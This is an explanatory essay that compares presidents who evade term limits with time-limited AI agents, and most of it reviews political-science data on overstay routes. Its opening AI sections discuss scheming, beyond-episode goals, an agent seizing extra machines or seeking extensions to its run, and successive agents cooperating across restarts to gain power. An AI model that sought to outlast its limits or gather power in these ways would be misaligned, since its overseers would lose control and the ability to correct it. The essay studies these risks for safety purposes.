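# Term-limit evasion by political leaders as an analogue for time-limited AI agents

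## What are term limits, and what is a time-limited AI agent?

A term limit is a rule that caps how many terms a person may hold an office, in a row or over a lifetime. Most countries with a powerful elected president have one. A time-limited AI agent is an AI system that developers build to work for a bounded period, such as a single task or conversation, and then stop. Both arrangements give an actor power for a fixed time, and their defenders expect the actor to gather less power as a result. Constitution writers assume that a president may well want to stay and take that choice away, whereas writers on AI safety hope for an agent that would have nothing to gain by staying.

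### Forms of term limit

*On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) defines a term limit as a constitutional restriction on the number of fixed terms a head of state may serve. A fixed term of four or five years gives a president enough security to adopt policies whose drawbacks appear before their benefits, and the election at the end holds the president accountable for them. Prime ministers seldom face term limits because a parliament can dismiss them at any time.

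Term limits vary in how many terms they allow and in whether a former president may return. The *Report on Term-Limits* (2018) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, classified the rules then in force. Mexico and South Korea allowed a president one term in a lifetime, while the United States, Poland and South Africa allowed two. Brazil and France allowed two consecutive terms and let the same person run again after a break. Chile, Peru and Uruguay barred consecutive terms but did not limit the total number. A few countries, including Belarus and Venezuela, had no limit.

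The mix of rules was different over the longer run. Among 428 constitutions since 1789 that gave the head of state a fixed term, Ginsburg and colleagues found that more than 60 percent set some term limit. The most common rule, in 27 percent, was a ban on successive terms. Another 20 percent allowed two terms in all, 8 percent allowed two in a row and then required a break, and only 3 percent allowed one term for life. The average time that a head of state subject to limits could legally serve rose from just over four years in 1875 to nearly eight in 2006.

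Term limits remain the norm. According to GIGA (2020), a German research institute, only four of 39 African presidential democracies and four of 19 Latin American ones had constitutions without term limits at the start of 2020. But governments still remove them. Freedom House (2026), which monitors political rights around the world, reports that El Salvador's legislature abolished presidential term limits in July 2025 and lengthened the term from five years to six.

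Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarians comply more readily with consecutive term limits than with lifetime ones, because a consecutive limit leaves open a return to power.

A term limit can start as a custom. George Washington left office after two terms, and his successors treated two terms as the limit until Franklin Roosevelt won a third in 1940 and later a fourth. The Twenty-Second Amendment, ratified in 1951, made the limit part of the Constitution.

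### What the limits are for

Simón Bolívar, who led much of South America to independence, warned that it is dangerous to "permit one citizen to retain power for an extended period". He argued that the people get used to obeying and the ruler gets used to commanding, but he changed his mind once he held executive office himself.

Modern defenders make the same case by pointing to the advantages of incumbency. A sitting president sets the agenda, gets more media coverage and controls the machinery of the state. Voters tend to stick with what they know, and good challengers may decide not to run. After a president has spent years in office, the public may be less able to judge whether to keep that president. Ginsburg and colleagues therefore describe a term limit as a precommitment. The people bind themselves before they know whom they will be tempted to keep, and they accept that they will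 lose some good presidents.

The Venice Commission calls regular change of the officeholder "the very method" for preventing a president from accumulating too much power. It adds that an opposition party that expects a vacancy has less reason to attempt a coup.

How fast an incumbent's advantage grows is less certain than Bolívar's warning suggests. Ginsburg and colleagues found only thin evidence, from elections to the United States Congress, which indicated that most of the electoral benefit comes with the first re-election and does not keep rising. This evidence does not show how much power a president gains over the years by appointing loyal judges, generals and officials.

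Early critics predicted that a term limit would create a motive for breaking it. Two framers of the American constitution raised this concern. Alexander Hamilton thought that a president facing forced retirement would use a war or other emergency to stay in office, and Gouverneur Morris feared that such a president would stay by force. Many presidents have since tried gentler methods, such as amending their country's constitution. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg et al., 2020) covers 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000 and finds that nearly one in four of those who faced a term limit tried to evade it.

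### Agents, instances and episodes

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps. It may run code, search the web, send messages or operate other programs, without needing a person to approve each step. Most current agents run on a large language model, whose abilities are stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers set during training.

An operator can run the same weights on many machines at once, and each running copy is an instance. An episode is a bounded stretch of activity, such as one conversation or coding job, and the instance stops running when it ends. The weights remain, and a new instance with the same weights may continue the work, sometimes using notes the earlier one left.

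The worry about such agents starts from the observation that power, in the sense of resources, authority or options that serve many ends, is useful to almost any actor with a goal. An agent built to cure a disease and an agent built to maximise a company's profits have different goals, but money, computing capacity and protection against shutdown would help both.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes how an AI that wanted power later might behave well while its developers were training and testing it, so that it could still act on its own aims afterwards. Carlsmith calls this scheming. If behaving well in training is a good route to power, a very wide range of goals would give a model reason to scheme. Carlsmith subjectively estimated a probability of about 25 percent that a goal-directed model would scheme if it were somewhat above human level, understood its situation, and had been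 trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks.

Scheming in his sense requires a beyond-episode goal, which is a goal about outcomes after the current episode ends. Without one, an agent has much less reason to gather power. Suppose an agent processes 10 records an hour and wants to process as many as it can. It could spend five hours seizing a second machine, doing no other work, and then process 20 an hour. If only the next eight hours count, seizing the machine yields 60 records, compared with 80 from continuing to work. If the next hundred hours count, it yields 1,900, compared with 1,000. The two plans break even at ten hours, and any risk of getting caught makes that point later.

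By the same arithmetic, a short horizon weakens the motive but doesn't remove it. If the agent could seize the machine in ten minutes, it would still come out ahead within the eight hours. Carlsmith grants that a model that cares only about its reward in the present episode might still try to escape or take over to get it, especially when the episode is long.

### Two meanings of "episode"

How long an episode lasts turns out to be harder to settle than it looks. Carlsmith separates two concepts that people easily run together.

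The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that developers choose, with a reward at the end. It might be one game for a chess program or one conversation for a chatbot. The incentivized episode is the span of time over which training directly pressures the model to optimise for results. Training makes small adjustments to the model's weights that push it towards behaviour that scored well. If those adjustments respond only to what happens within ten minutes of an action, the incentivized episode is ten minutes long, because training never directly penalises the model for later results. The incentivized episode can be no longer than the whole training run. A model trained from 1 January to 1 July cannot have lost reward over consequences that took more than six months to appear.

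Carlsmith uses a small game to show how the incentivized episode can differ from what developers call an episode. Each day an agent can take 1 point of reward for itself, or pass up that point and give 10 to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode. If training rewards only the current day, the agent should learn to take the point. Krueger and colleagues ran this kind of test on simple agents in 2020 and found that one common training method, a basic policy gradient, produces agents that take it. For that method, a day is the incentivized episode. With another method, Q-learning, some agents learned to give the points away almost 90 percent of the time, although the experimenters had set the algorithm to ignore reward on future days. In those runs, training pushed the agent to look beyond the day designated as the episode.

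Extra layers of selection can have the same effect. Suppose developers train a thousand game-playing agents for a hundred games each, then keep the one that does best in the last game. An agent that sacrificed early games to get better at the last would have an edge, so there is some pressure to plan across games even if each game has its own reward. Carlsmith thinks this pressure may be much weaker than the pressure from gradients. He advises looking closely at the details of a training process and running experiments, because calling a period of training an "episode" doesn't establish what incentives the agent has.

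Even if developers measure the incentivized episode correctly, they can't be sure what the model will end up wanting. In another of Carlsmith's examples, developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins in the next ten minutes or over all time, and both goals could earn the same reward. Carlsmith cites humans as a precedent. Evolution has been running for only a few billion years and cannot have selected anyone for effects a trillion years away, yet some people aim at outcomes that distant.

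### Tenure and horizon

The coin example distinguishes two quantities that people often conflate when they call an actor "short-term". Tenure is how long an actor holds its position and can act from it. Horizon is how far into the future the outcomes it cares about extend. Either can be long or short regardless of the other.

| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **Short tenure** | A temporary worker who wants only to get through the shift; an agent that answers one question and cares only about that answer | Most presidents; an agent that runs for ten minutes and wants gold coins over all time |
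| **Long tenure** | A ruler for life who spends everything on this year's comforts; an agent that runs for months and takes the single point every day | A ruler for life who means to found a dynasty; an agent that manages a forest for decades and cares about its state a century on |

Most presidents belong in the top right. They leave after four, eight or ten years, but they care what happens afterward to their laws, their party, their reputation and perhaps their liberty. According to Ginsburg and colleagues, one benefit of term limits is that leaders who know they must leave have reason to prepare successors and build parties that will continue their policies. A president who accepts the limit can therefore still pursue long-term aims through other people.

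A term limit restricts how long a president can stay in office but does not shorten the president's view of the future. The argument for time-limited AI agents depends on the agent's horizon, which is how far into the future its goals extend. An agent that cares about nothing after the episode gains little from power that would be useful only later. A timer that shuts an agent down after an hour is a term limit in the constitutional sense, and by itself it does not guarantee anything about the agent's goals. If the agent's horizon is longer than an hour, it may have reason to seek an extension, meaning any act that gains it time beyond the original limit, or to arrange matters for its successor. An agent with a short horizon would have little use for long-term power even if nobody ever shut it down.

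Developers also have more control over tenure than over horizon. They can set tenure directly by ending the run, but training only lets them influence horizon, and they may find the results hard to check.

### Earlier comparisons

Few people have applied term limits to AI directly. The closest work is an informal essay on an online forum about how societies restrain rulers. The essay argues that long-serving leaders become dangerous because they gradually fill important posts with loyalists, and asks whether a very capable AI could exist only for a limited time. The author had found no earlier discussion of the idea there and was doubtful about it. An AI that could achieve more of its goal by running longer would have a reason to remove the time limit and neutralise anyone who resisted.

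A reader of the essay raised a different objection. A trading agent restarted each morning makes more money today if yesterday's version set up a profitable deal, so a series of time-limited agents might learn to cooperate across restarts and seek power as a group. This objection requires only that each agent gain from what the previous one did, whereas the essay's requires an agent with a horizon longer than its tenure. Neither the essay nor the reply tests its claim against the record of presidents.

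Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, makes a related proposal that regulators should judge AI agents by how autonomously they operate, whereas many existing rules look at the amount of computation. That would lead regulators to consider how long an agent works unsupervised, but Osogami's argument is about planning ability and catastrophic risk and does not draw on term limits. The comparison therefore has to combine research on presidents in comparative politics with research on goals and training in AI safety.

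## How often do presidents outstay their term limits, and by what routes?

Between a quarter and a third of leaders who reach the end of their last permitted term try to stay in office, and most of those who try succeed. The range comes from studies that cover different periods and regions and do not all count the same thing. Since 2000, those trying to stay have mostly done so by amending the constitution, replacing it, or finding judges willing to reinterpret it.

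### Four counts

The fullest record of recent attempts is *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, by Mila Versteeg and four co-authors. They listed the countries whose constitutions had contained a presidential term limit at any point after 2000 and found 234 cases, in 106 countries up to August 2018, in which a president's last permitted term was due to end. For each case, they used news reports and scholarship on the preceding years to record whether the president tried to stay, how, and with what result. Presidents tried to stay in 60 cases and succeeded in 40 of them.

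Presidents tried to stay in office at 60 of 234 scheduled term expiries, or 26 percent. Versteeg and colleagues also write that about one-third of those who reached the end of their term tried to remain, most likely because this figure leaves out presidents who lost an election, died or fell to a coup before then. One-third would imply that about 180 leaders were still in office when the limit came due. Outside the world's strongest democracies, Versteeg and colleagues put the share who tried at about half.

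The choice of denominator matters just as much in older data. Ginsburg and colleagues examined 644 heads of state who had faced a term limit since 1875. Of these, 292 left early and 352 served at least until the limit. Eighty-nine of the 352 tried to stay longer, and 71 succeeded. The 89 who tried were 25 percent of the leaders who reached their limit, but 14 percent of all who faced one.

The success rate in that longer series is 80 percent, compared with 67 percent since 2000. The 80 percent figure is probably too high, because abandoned attempts are less likely to be recorded than successful ones. A president who sounded out the legislature in 1890 and gave up, for example, may have left no trace. Ginsburg and colleagues acknowledge that unrealised attempts are hard to detect in a sample of this size.

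McKie's *Comparative Continuismo* followed 207 presidents in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia who had reached the end of their terms since the "third wave" of democratisation began in the 1970s. Thirty percent tried to get around the limit, and the rest stepped down. Versteeg and colleagues report a much higher share, one-half, outside the strongest democracies. This may be because they included authoritarian states such as Sudan and Tajikistan, while McKie studied developing democracies.

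A fourth count, *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2023, updated June 2024), classifies all 54 African countries. It was published by the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, a research centre funded by the United States government. In 14 countries, a leader had evaded the limit and stayed beyond two terms. Eight had no two-term limit, and in another eight a military coup had suspended or disrupted the constitution. These 30 countries had no working limit. Of the rest, 18 were upholding their limits, and in six no president had yet reached the limit.

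Excluding the coups, a term limit had come due in 32 African countries, and leaders had evaded it in 14 of them, or 44 percent. This rate is higher than the rates for individual leaders partly because it counts countries, so a country where several presidents in a row left on time counts only once. It also reflects what leaders did, whereas the GIGA figure of four African presidential democracies without limits in 2020 reflected only what constitutions contained.

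The Africa Center for Strategic Studies argues that African leaders increasingly respected term limits between 2000 and 2015, but that the trend has since reversed. The dates it lists give this some support. Six of the 14 countries first changed or removed their limit between 2002 and 2011, and eight did so between 2015 and 2023. The leaders who evaded limits had a median of 16 years in office, compared with an average of five years for leaders in the countries that upheld them.

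| Study | Period | What it counts | Tried to stay | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versteeg and colleagues | 2000 to August 2018 | 234 term expiries, 106 countries | 60 | 40 |
| Ginsburg and colleagues | Since 1875 | 352 leaders who reached their limit | 89 | 71 |
| McKie | Since the third wave | 207 presidents, developing democracies | 30 percent | Most of those who tried |
| Africa Center for Strategic Studies | As of June 2024 | 54 African countries | Not counted separately | 14 countries |

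### What counts as an attempt

Failed attempts take more judgement to identify than successful ones, in which the president stays in office after the term ends. Versteeg and colleagues always count a formal step, such as introducing an amendment or bringing a court case, as an attempt. For informal proposals, they consider whether the president took concrete steps and whether the idea set off unrest, such as large protests or a campaign of intimidation.

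In Zambia, Frederick Chiluba pushed for an amendment and harassed his opponents, then withdrew his support the day before the bill was due in parliament because he might lose. The paper counts this as a failed attempt, even though the amendment never reached a vote. In Argentina, supporters of Cristina Fernández de Kirchner floated a third term in 2012 and provoked big street protests, but she never endorsed the idea or acted on it, so the paper does not count it. The paper acknowledges that such decisions are subjective and says that they affect only a few cases.

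Presidents who wanted to stay but judged it hopeless are a larger problem, because they look the same as presidents who were happy to go. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana counts as having complied, but he later admitted that he had wanted to overstay and had not tried because he knew it would fail. Nobody knows how many others did the same. If 20 of the roughly 120 leaders who left on time since 2000 were like Rawlings, counting them as failed attempts would raise the share who tried from 33 to 44 percent and lower the success rate from 67 to 50 percent.

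McKie offers indirect evidence that such leaders exist. Elections were most competitive where presidents did not try to stay, less so where they tried and failed, and least where they succeeded. We would expect this pattern if presidents estimate their chances before they act and are mostly right. The published success rates therefore describe leaders who thought they could win, and a president picked at random would do worse.

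Other rules of counting have smaller effects:

- Six of the 60 attempts since 2000 would have benefited someone other than the sitting president. In Costa Rica, for example, the former president Óscar Arias and his supporters asked the courts to let him run again. Without these six, there are 54 attempts.
- A president can appear more than once. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia counts as a success for 2006, when an amendment gave him a second term, and as a failure for 2010, when he sought a third.
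- A president whose term had not expired by August 2018 does not appear at all. China's legislature abolished the limit on Xi Jinping's presidency in March 2018 with two votes against, but his term ran until 2023 and the dataset leaves him out.
- A president who abolishes the limit has no further expiry dates. Decades of extra rule can therefore add up to a single entry.

Two studies can also classify the same president differently. Daniel arap Moi left Kenya's presidency in 2002, and the Africa Center for Strategic Studies lists him as having adhered to the limit. Versteeg and colleagues count a failed evasion because he tried to install a successor whom he expected to control. In Senegal, Abdoulaye Wade persuaded the constitutional court to let him run for a third term in 2012, then lost the election. Versteeg and colleagues code this as a success because his legal argument prevailed, while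 the Africa Center lists the limit as having survived a challenge. If success means staying in office past the limit, Wade failed, and Versteeg and colleagues' count of successes falls from 40 to 39.

Classification also affects the best-known finding of *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, that none of the 60 attempts involved ignoring the constitution outright. Ginsburg and colleagues list three overstays since 2000 in which leaders seem to have shown less respect for the law. They record that Niger's president, Mamadou Tandja, overstayed in 2009 by suspending the constitution or using emergency rule. They place Angola and Eritrea, both in 2007, in a category for leaders who disregarded the constitution or whose means were unclear. Versteeg and colleagues classify Angola as a case of delayed elections and exclude Eritrea because its constitution never took effect.

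The finding still holds in a weaker form. Leaders who overstay now nearly always give a legal reason, even a thin one. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that they do so because a term limit is a bright-line rule, so clear that anyone can see whether a leader has broken it. China's government, for example, routinely violates the constitution's guarantee of free speech without amending it, but the party did amend the constitution when Xi wanted to stay beyond ten years.

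### Amending the limit

The 60 attempts since 2000 fall into five routes.

| Main route | Attempts | Successes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 | Rwanda, 2015 |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 | Bolivia, 2009 |
| Having courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 | Nicaragua, 2009 |
| Installing a controlled placeholder | 6 | 2 | Russia, 2008 |
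| Delaying elections | 3 | 3 | Angola, from 2002 |
| **Total** | **60** | **40** | |

Some percentages in the essay do not match its counts. For example, it lists a 60 percent success rate for amendments, but 25 out of 40 is 62.5 percent. The counts are more reliable because they add up to 60 and 40. Nine of the attempts combined two routes, and all nine succeeded.

Amending the constitution has become a more common route, accounting for two-thirds of the attempts since 2000, compared with 40 of the 89 that Ginsburg and colleagues found since 1875. In another 29 of the 89, leaders sought to replace the constitution entirely. Leaders who amended the constitution typically stayed about four extra years, while those who replaced it stayed about six and those who suspended it about ten.

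Amending the constitution appeals to presidents because it lets them stay in office without breaking the law. But most constitutions require a legislative supermajority, a referendum or both for an amendment, so the president has to show a good deal of support in public.

Rwanda amended its constitution easily to let its president stay. Paul Kagame's second term was due to end in 2017. In 2015, prominent members of his party called for him to stay, and 3.6 million people, in a country with about six million voters, signed petitions asking parliament to let him run again. The party then backed the idea, and legislators drafted an amendment. The constitution made the president's term harder to change than most provisions, requiring approval from three-quarters of each chamber and then from a majority of voters in a referendum. Parliament passed the amendment overwhelmingly, and more than 98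 percent of voters approved it. A small opposition party had asked the highest court to stop the process, but the court dismissed the case. Kagame kept quiet about his plans until the amendment had passed, then announced that he could "only accept" what the people had asked of him.

The amendment cut the presidential term from seven years to five, renewable once, which limits Kagame's successors to ten years in office. But it also gave Kagame one more seven-year term and applied the new limit to him only after that. He won the seven-year term in 2017 and the first of the five-year terms in 2024, and he can lawfully remain in office until 2034.

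Three of the 40 attempts at amendment were tailored to a single president in this way. Four others were attempts to lengthen the term, and two of those succeeded. Most of the rest were proposals to abolish the limit or to add one more term. All 16 proposals to abolish the limit passed, but 11 of the 15 to add a term failed.

As Versteeg and colleagues point out, the difference in success rates most likely reflects differences between the presidents, not an advantage in asking for more. A president who controls the legislature and faces little opposition can pass almost any amendment, and abolition saves having to come back for another. One who is short of votes may hope that a single extra term will seem modest enough to win over the doubters. The modest proposals therefore come disproportionately from presidents who were already at risk of losing. Had the 11 who failed asked for abolition,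 they would probably have failed by more.

McKie's results fit this account, since full abolition was most common where elections were least competitive. The explanation remains an inference, because neither study could include a president making both proposals at the same time. Some leaders did make them one after the other. In 2003, Tajikistan's Emomali Rahmon held a referendum that allowed two seven-year terms instead of one, counted from the next election. In 2016, with his power secure, he held another that removed his limit. Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev likewise got a one-off extension before his limit was removed.

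The perfect record for abolition is also partly a result of how cases are counted. The unit is a term expiry, so a president who fails once but succeeds before the term runs out counts as a success. Hugo Chávez of Venezuela lost a referendum on re-election in 2007 but won a similar one in February 2009, so his defeat is left out of the count.

Abolishing a term limit does not always remove every legal barrier to staying in office. Uganda abolished its limit in 2005, but its constitution also barred anyone over 75 from the presidency. Yoweri Museveni, in power since 1986, would have been too old to run in 2021. The legislature removed the age cap in 2017.

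### New constitutions and cooperative courts

A president who cannot amend the constitution, or does not want to risk trying, may argue that terms served under the old constitution do not count toward the limit in a new constitution.

Evo Morales of Bolivia won his first presidential election in 2005, when the constitution barred consecutive terms. He oversaw the writing of a new constitution, which took effect in 2009 and allowed two terms in a row. Morales won again that year, and in 2013 the constitutional court ruled that his first term did not count toward the new limit. His opponents objected that another term would be his third, and that he had reportedly promised during the drafting not to run in 2014. He ran that year and won.

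This route succeeded in all five cases where it was the main strategy, and in three more where it supported another. That record is weaker evidence of its power than it seems, because few presidents can arrange a new constitution just to stay in office. A constituent assembly may rewrite much else and is harder to control than a legislature. Robert Mugabe called for a new constitution in Zimbabwe and got one that limited presidential terms for the first time. When Colombia's constitutional court told Uribe that he could have a third term only through a constituent assembly, he chose to leave. Presidents tend to use this route when a new constitution is coming anyway. They also often need judges to accept it, and in five of the eight cases they went to court.

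Besides approving restarts, courts can reinterpret the term limit itself. They have been asked to do so in six cases since 2000 and agreed in five. Four of those five involved sitting presidents, in Nicaragua, Burundi, Honduras and Bolivia, and the fifth involved Óscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica. The unsuccessful case concerned Bharrat Jagdeo, a former president of Guyana. The private citizen who brought it won in Guyana's appellate court, but the Caribbean Court of Justice, a higher regional court, reversed the decision in 2018.

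A numerical term limit is hard to interpret away, but Nicaragua's supreme court did so in October 2009. The constitution allowed a president two terms, separated by at least five years out of office. Daniel Ortega, who had governed in the 1980s and returned in 2007, challenged this limit, and the court ruled for him. It held that constitutional values outrank constitutional rules, and that limiting presidents but not legislators violated the value of equal participation. It also held that the original constitution of 1987 outranked later amendments, including the 1995 amendment that introduced the limit. Finally, it held that barring Ortega from re-election would cause his "political death", which human rights treaties forbade. Ortega won in 2011, and in 2014 he had the limit removed from the constitution's text.

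Bolivia's court went further in 2017. By then Morales had used up the extra term that his restarted count had given him, and voters had narrowly rejected an amendment in 2016. The court accepted a human rights argument like Nicaragua's. The limit appeared in four articles of the 2009 constitution, but the court also found that its drafters had never really wanted term limits, because they had agreed to them only as a political compromise.

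A president who uses this route has to persuade only a few judges and can bypass the legislature and the voters. It works best for a president who already controls the court, which helps explain the success rate. Courts helped in 30 percent of all successful evasions since 2000, including cases where judges approved a restarted count of terms or a delay. Ginsburg and colleagues say their data cannot capture judicial reinterpretation, so the longer series will miss some such evasions.

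### Placeholders and delays

The least successful route is to leave office but keep power by governing through a successor who seems easy to control. Because most presidents have a preferred successor, Versteeg and colleagues count a case as evasion only when people in the country widely see the successor as dependent on the president, for instance because of inexperience or family ties. They found six attempts, two of which succeeded.

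Russia is the best-known case of a president successfully evading a term limit through a stand-in successor. Its constitution allowed no more than two consecutive terms but let a former president return after a break. When Vladimir Putin's second term ended in 2008, he backed Dmitry Medvedev, who had never held elected office, for president and became prime minister himself. Observers generally regarded Putin as the more powerful of the two, and the handling of that year's war in Georgia supported that view. Later in 2008, an amendment lengthened future presidential terms from four years to six. Medvedev stood aside in 2012, and Putin won the presidency that year and again in 2018.

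Putin had two advantages that few presidents share. Medvedev remained loyal, and Russia's limit applied only to consecutive terms, so Putin needed a stand-in for only four years. Dixon and Landau argue that would-be authoritarians comply more readily with consecutive limits. This case fits their argument well, but Putin gave up little by complying.

Putin would have reached the limit again in 2024, and this time he changed the rule. Amendments that Russian voters approved in 2020 capped every president at two terms in a lifetime but excluded terms that sitting or former presidents had already served. Putin could therefore run in 2024, when he won, and can run once more in 2030. A win then would keep him in office until 2036. As in Rwanda, the general rule became stricter while the incumbent gained up to 12 years. Of the five routes, Putin used amendment, but the amendments also restarted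 his term count, as in the new-constitution route.

The other success is doubtful. Heydar Aliyev of Azerbaijan was gravely ill when his son Ilham took over as president in October 2003 after a fraudulent election, and Heydar died less than two months later. The family kept power, but Heydar had hardly any time to control his successor.

Leaders used placeholders long before these cases. Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic, declined to run in 1938, citing the American custom of two terms, and handed the presidency to his vice president. He later took it back, and in 1952 he passed it to his brother. A study that only compares dates in office with the legal maximum may record such a leader as having left on time.

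Delaying elections is rare, though it comes closest to the popular image of a ruler who refuses to go. It was the main strategy in three cases, Angola, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and all three count as successes. Sudan's Omar al-Bashir used it as a supplementary strategy when he held no election between 2005 and 2010. The president needs a believable reason, usually war or serious disorder, and that reason stops being believable over time. A delay typically adds a year or two in office.

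Angola is an exception. José Eduardo dos Santos's term was due to end in 2002, the year a 27-year civil war ended. His government repeatedly postponed the presidential election, saying the country needed more time to prepare. A new constitution reset his term count in 2010, and the election took place in 2012. He served one more term and retired in 2017, about 15 years after his original limit.

### El Salvador, 2021 to 2025

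El Salvador went from banning consecutive presidential terms to having no term limit in a little over four years, first through the courts and then by constitutional amendment.

Nayib Bukele became president in 2019 for a single five-year term. Early in 2021 his party, New Ideas, won a two-thirds majority in the legislature. On 1 May, the day it first sat, the new legislature dismissed the five judges of the Constitutional Chamber, the part of the supreme court that decides constitutional cases, and appointed replacements. It also dismissed the attorney general.

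In September 2021 the new judges ruled that a president could run for a second consecutive term if he stepped aside six months before it began. Several articles of the constitution had until then prevented this, and the ruling did not change their wording. The electoral authority accepted the ruling. Bukele took leave from the presidency at the end of 2023 and won re-election in February 2024 with more than 80 percent of the vote.

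The ruling gave Bukele one more term, but the constitution still contained its old restrictions, and amending it was slow. One legislature had to approve a change and the next had to ratify it, so an election always came in between. His party first changed this procedure with an amendment, approved in 2024 and ratified in January 2025, that let a single legislature approve and ratify changes with three-quarters of its votes.

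On 31 July 2025 the legislature used the new procedure to permit indefinite re-election, by 57 votes to 3. The same package introduced the six-year term, abolished the second round of presidential elections, and moved the next election from 2029 to 2027.

Each of these steps made the next one easier. In 2021 an amendment would have had to wait for another legislature, but Bukele needed only five judges to get around the limit. By the time legislators openly took up the question, he was in his second term and his party held nearly every seat. Ortega had also gone through the court first in Nicaragua, and the amendment followed a little over four years later. A dataset built like that of Versteeg and colleagues would probably list Bukele twice, with a success through the courts for the term that expired in 2024 and another through amendment for the term that began that year.

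### Other recent changes

Several governments have loosened the limits on their leaders since the start of 2025. In January 2025 Nicaragua, which had already abolished its term limit, lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and made President Daniel Ortega's wife, Rosario Murillo, co-president. In October 2025 Chad's parliament extended the presidential term from five years to seven and removed the cap on the number of terms. Chad's president, Mahamat Déby, first took power in 2021 as head of a military council.

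Togo's case fits none of the five routes neatly. Faure Gnassingbé had been president since 2005. In 2024 the legislature adopted a new constitution that made the presidency largely ceremonial and gave executive power to a head of government, whom parliament chooses and who faces no term limit. Gnassingbé took that job in May 2025. Putin made a similar move in 2008, but he needed a loyal president and planned to return to the presidency. Gnassingbé needed neither a loyal president nor a return, because the presidency's powers had moved with him.

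## Which leaders try to stay, and why?

Leaders are most likely to try to outstay a term limit when they would lose a lot by leaving and expect the attempt to work. Researchers study motive mainly through what happens to presidents after they leave office. They study opportunity through election results, approval ratings and seats in the legislature, which are much easier to measure than what a president wants or fears.

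### What a president stands to lose

The presidency is worth more to its holder in some countries than in others. Baturo's *The Stakes of Losing Office, Term Limits and Democracy* (2010) argues that this difference helps explain who tries to stay, even among presidents who face similar constraints from other institutions. Office is most valuable where the public sector is large and corruption is common, and presidents lose the most by leaving where they are unlikely to keep the wealth and legal immunity that came with the job.

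Baturo tested this on presidents who held office between 1960 and 2005, leaving out military juntas, monarchies and one-party states. The analysis used ordinary regressions and event-history models, which follow each president until one of several outcomes occurs. Data were patchy for poorer countries and earlier years, and Baturo used statistical estimates for the missing 23 percent. Corruption is also hard to measure, so the results support the argument but don't settle how much each stake matters. Baturo's later book, *Democracy, Dictatorship, and Term Limits* (2014), extends the period to 2010 and covers 200 presidents with term limits, more than a quarter of whom managed to stay longer.

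Baturo cites a 2007 newspaper report from Zimbabwe that people with the right political connections could buy foreign currency at the official rate, use it to import cars, and sell them at a vast profit. Income of this kind lasts only as long as the political access does, so a president who relies on it loses much more on leaving office than one who lives on a salary and has savings in the bank.

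Former leaders also face a growing risk of trial. *Convicting Politicians for Corruption* reports that corruption convictions of former heads of government in their own countries have risen substantially since 2000. Sitting leaders probably notice these cases. Fidel Castro reacted angrily when British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet in 1998, and Baturo suggests he may have been thinking of his own fate. But it is hard to tell which former rulers a president compares himself with, or how long their fates stay relevant.

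The Spanish abstract of McKie's *Comparative Continuismo* reports that presidents who succeeded in changing their term limit were more likely to abolish it completely if recent presidents had faced prosecution after leaving office. The English abstract omits this result, so it may come from an earlier version of the analysis. Even if the pattern holds, prosecutions may not cause it, because losing power may be dangerous for other reasons in countries where each government puts the last one on trial.

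Leaders responsible for mass killings could once retire to another country without much fear of arrest. Political Violence at a Glance's *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (2018) argues that international prosecutions have made such exile unsafe, which gives these leaders a reason to stay in power. Its examples are Libya's Muammar Gaddafi, Côte d'Ivoire's Laurent Gbagbo and Syria's Bashar al-Assad. All three faced armed revolt, so they are only indirect evidence about presidents nearing a term limit. Assad later fled to Russia, in December 2024, which suggests that exile is still safe for a leader whose host will ignore foreign courts.

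Baturo (2016) argues in *Democracy, development, and career trajectories of former political leaders* that leaders are more willing to step down when they can expect a later career, and that their options depend on their background, the economy and how democratic the country is. He collected data on what leaders did before and after holding office between 1960 and 2010. *Blair Disease?*, which covers leaders of democracies over the same years, found that one in seven went into the private sector. A president of a poor autocracy can expect fewer such offers and has more to fear from a successor, so the motives for staying tend to occur together.

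### Unfinished programmes and worried allies

Some presidents want more time to finish what they started. The Inter-American Dialogue (2017), a policy institute in Washington, attributes the spread of re-election campaigns in Latin America to leaders who decided that staying in office was the best way to advance their political goals and satisfy their appetite for power. These motives are hard to tell apart, because a president who mainly wants power will also talk about unfinished work.

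Political ideology is a weak predictor of who tries to stay. Ginsburg and colleagues note that Álvaro Uribe, on the right, and Hugo Chávez, on the left, both sought to extend their time in office. How a president treats potential successors might be a better clue to motive. A president who cares mostly about a programme should be fairly content to hand it to a capable ally, whereas one who wants the office itself has reason to keep capable allies weak. This test isn't decisive, since a president may sincerely believe that nobody else can do the job.

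Allies often press a president to stay because their own jobs, contracts and protection depend on it. *The Institutionalization of Political Power in Africa* (Posner and Young, 2007) examines all 18 directly elected African presidents who reached a two-term limit between 1990 and 2005 (three terms in Seychelles). All 18 faced strong calls from supporters to find a way to stay, but nine tried to and the rest left. Pressure from supporters therefore cannot by itself explain who tried, although it may have swayed some presidents who were undecided.

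Other allies want the president to leave. A term limit opens up the top job, which senior politicians may have waited years for. When Frederick Chiluba sought a third term in Zambia, 15 senior members of his party's executive committee opposed him, and 59 of the party's legislators, including his vice president, signed a pledge to block the attempt. Their opposition stopped him, though we don't know how many of them acted on principle and how many hoped for promotion.

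### Who has the opportunity

Most presidents would probably like to stay in office if staying had no downsides. Corrales (2016), in *Can Anyone Stop the President?*, reviewed 36 Latin American cases between 1984 and 2016 and found that people's positions on term limits mostly depended on the offices they held. Presidents pushed to relax the limits, and opposition parties resisted. The balance of power between them varied from case to case. The president's approval rating predicted success better than ideology or the governing party's share of seats in Congress.

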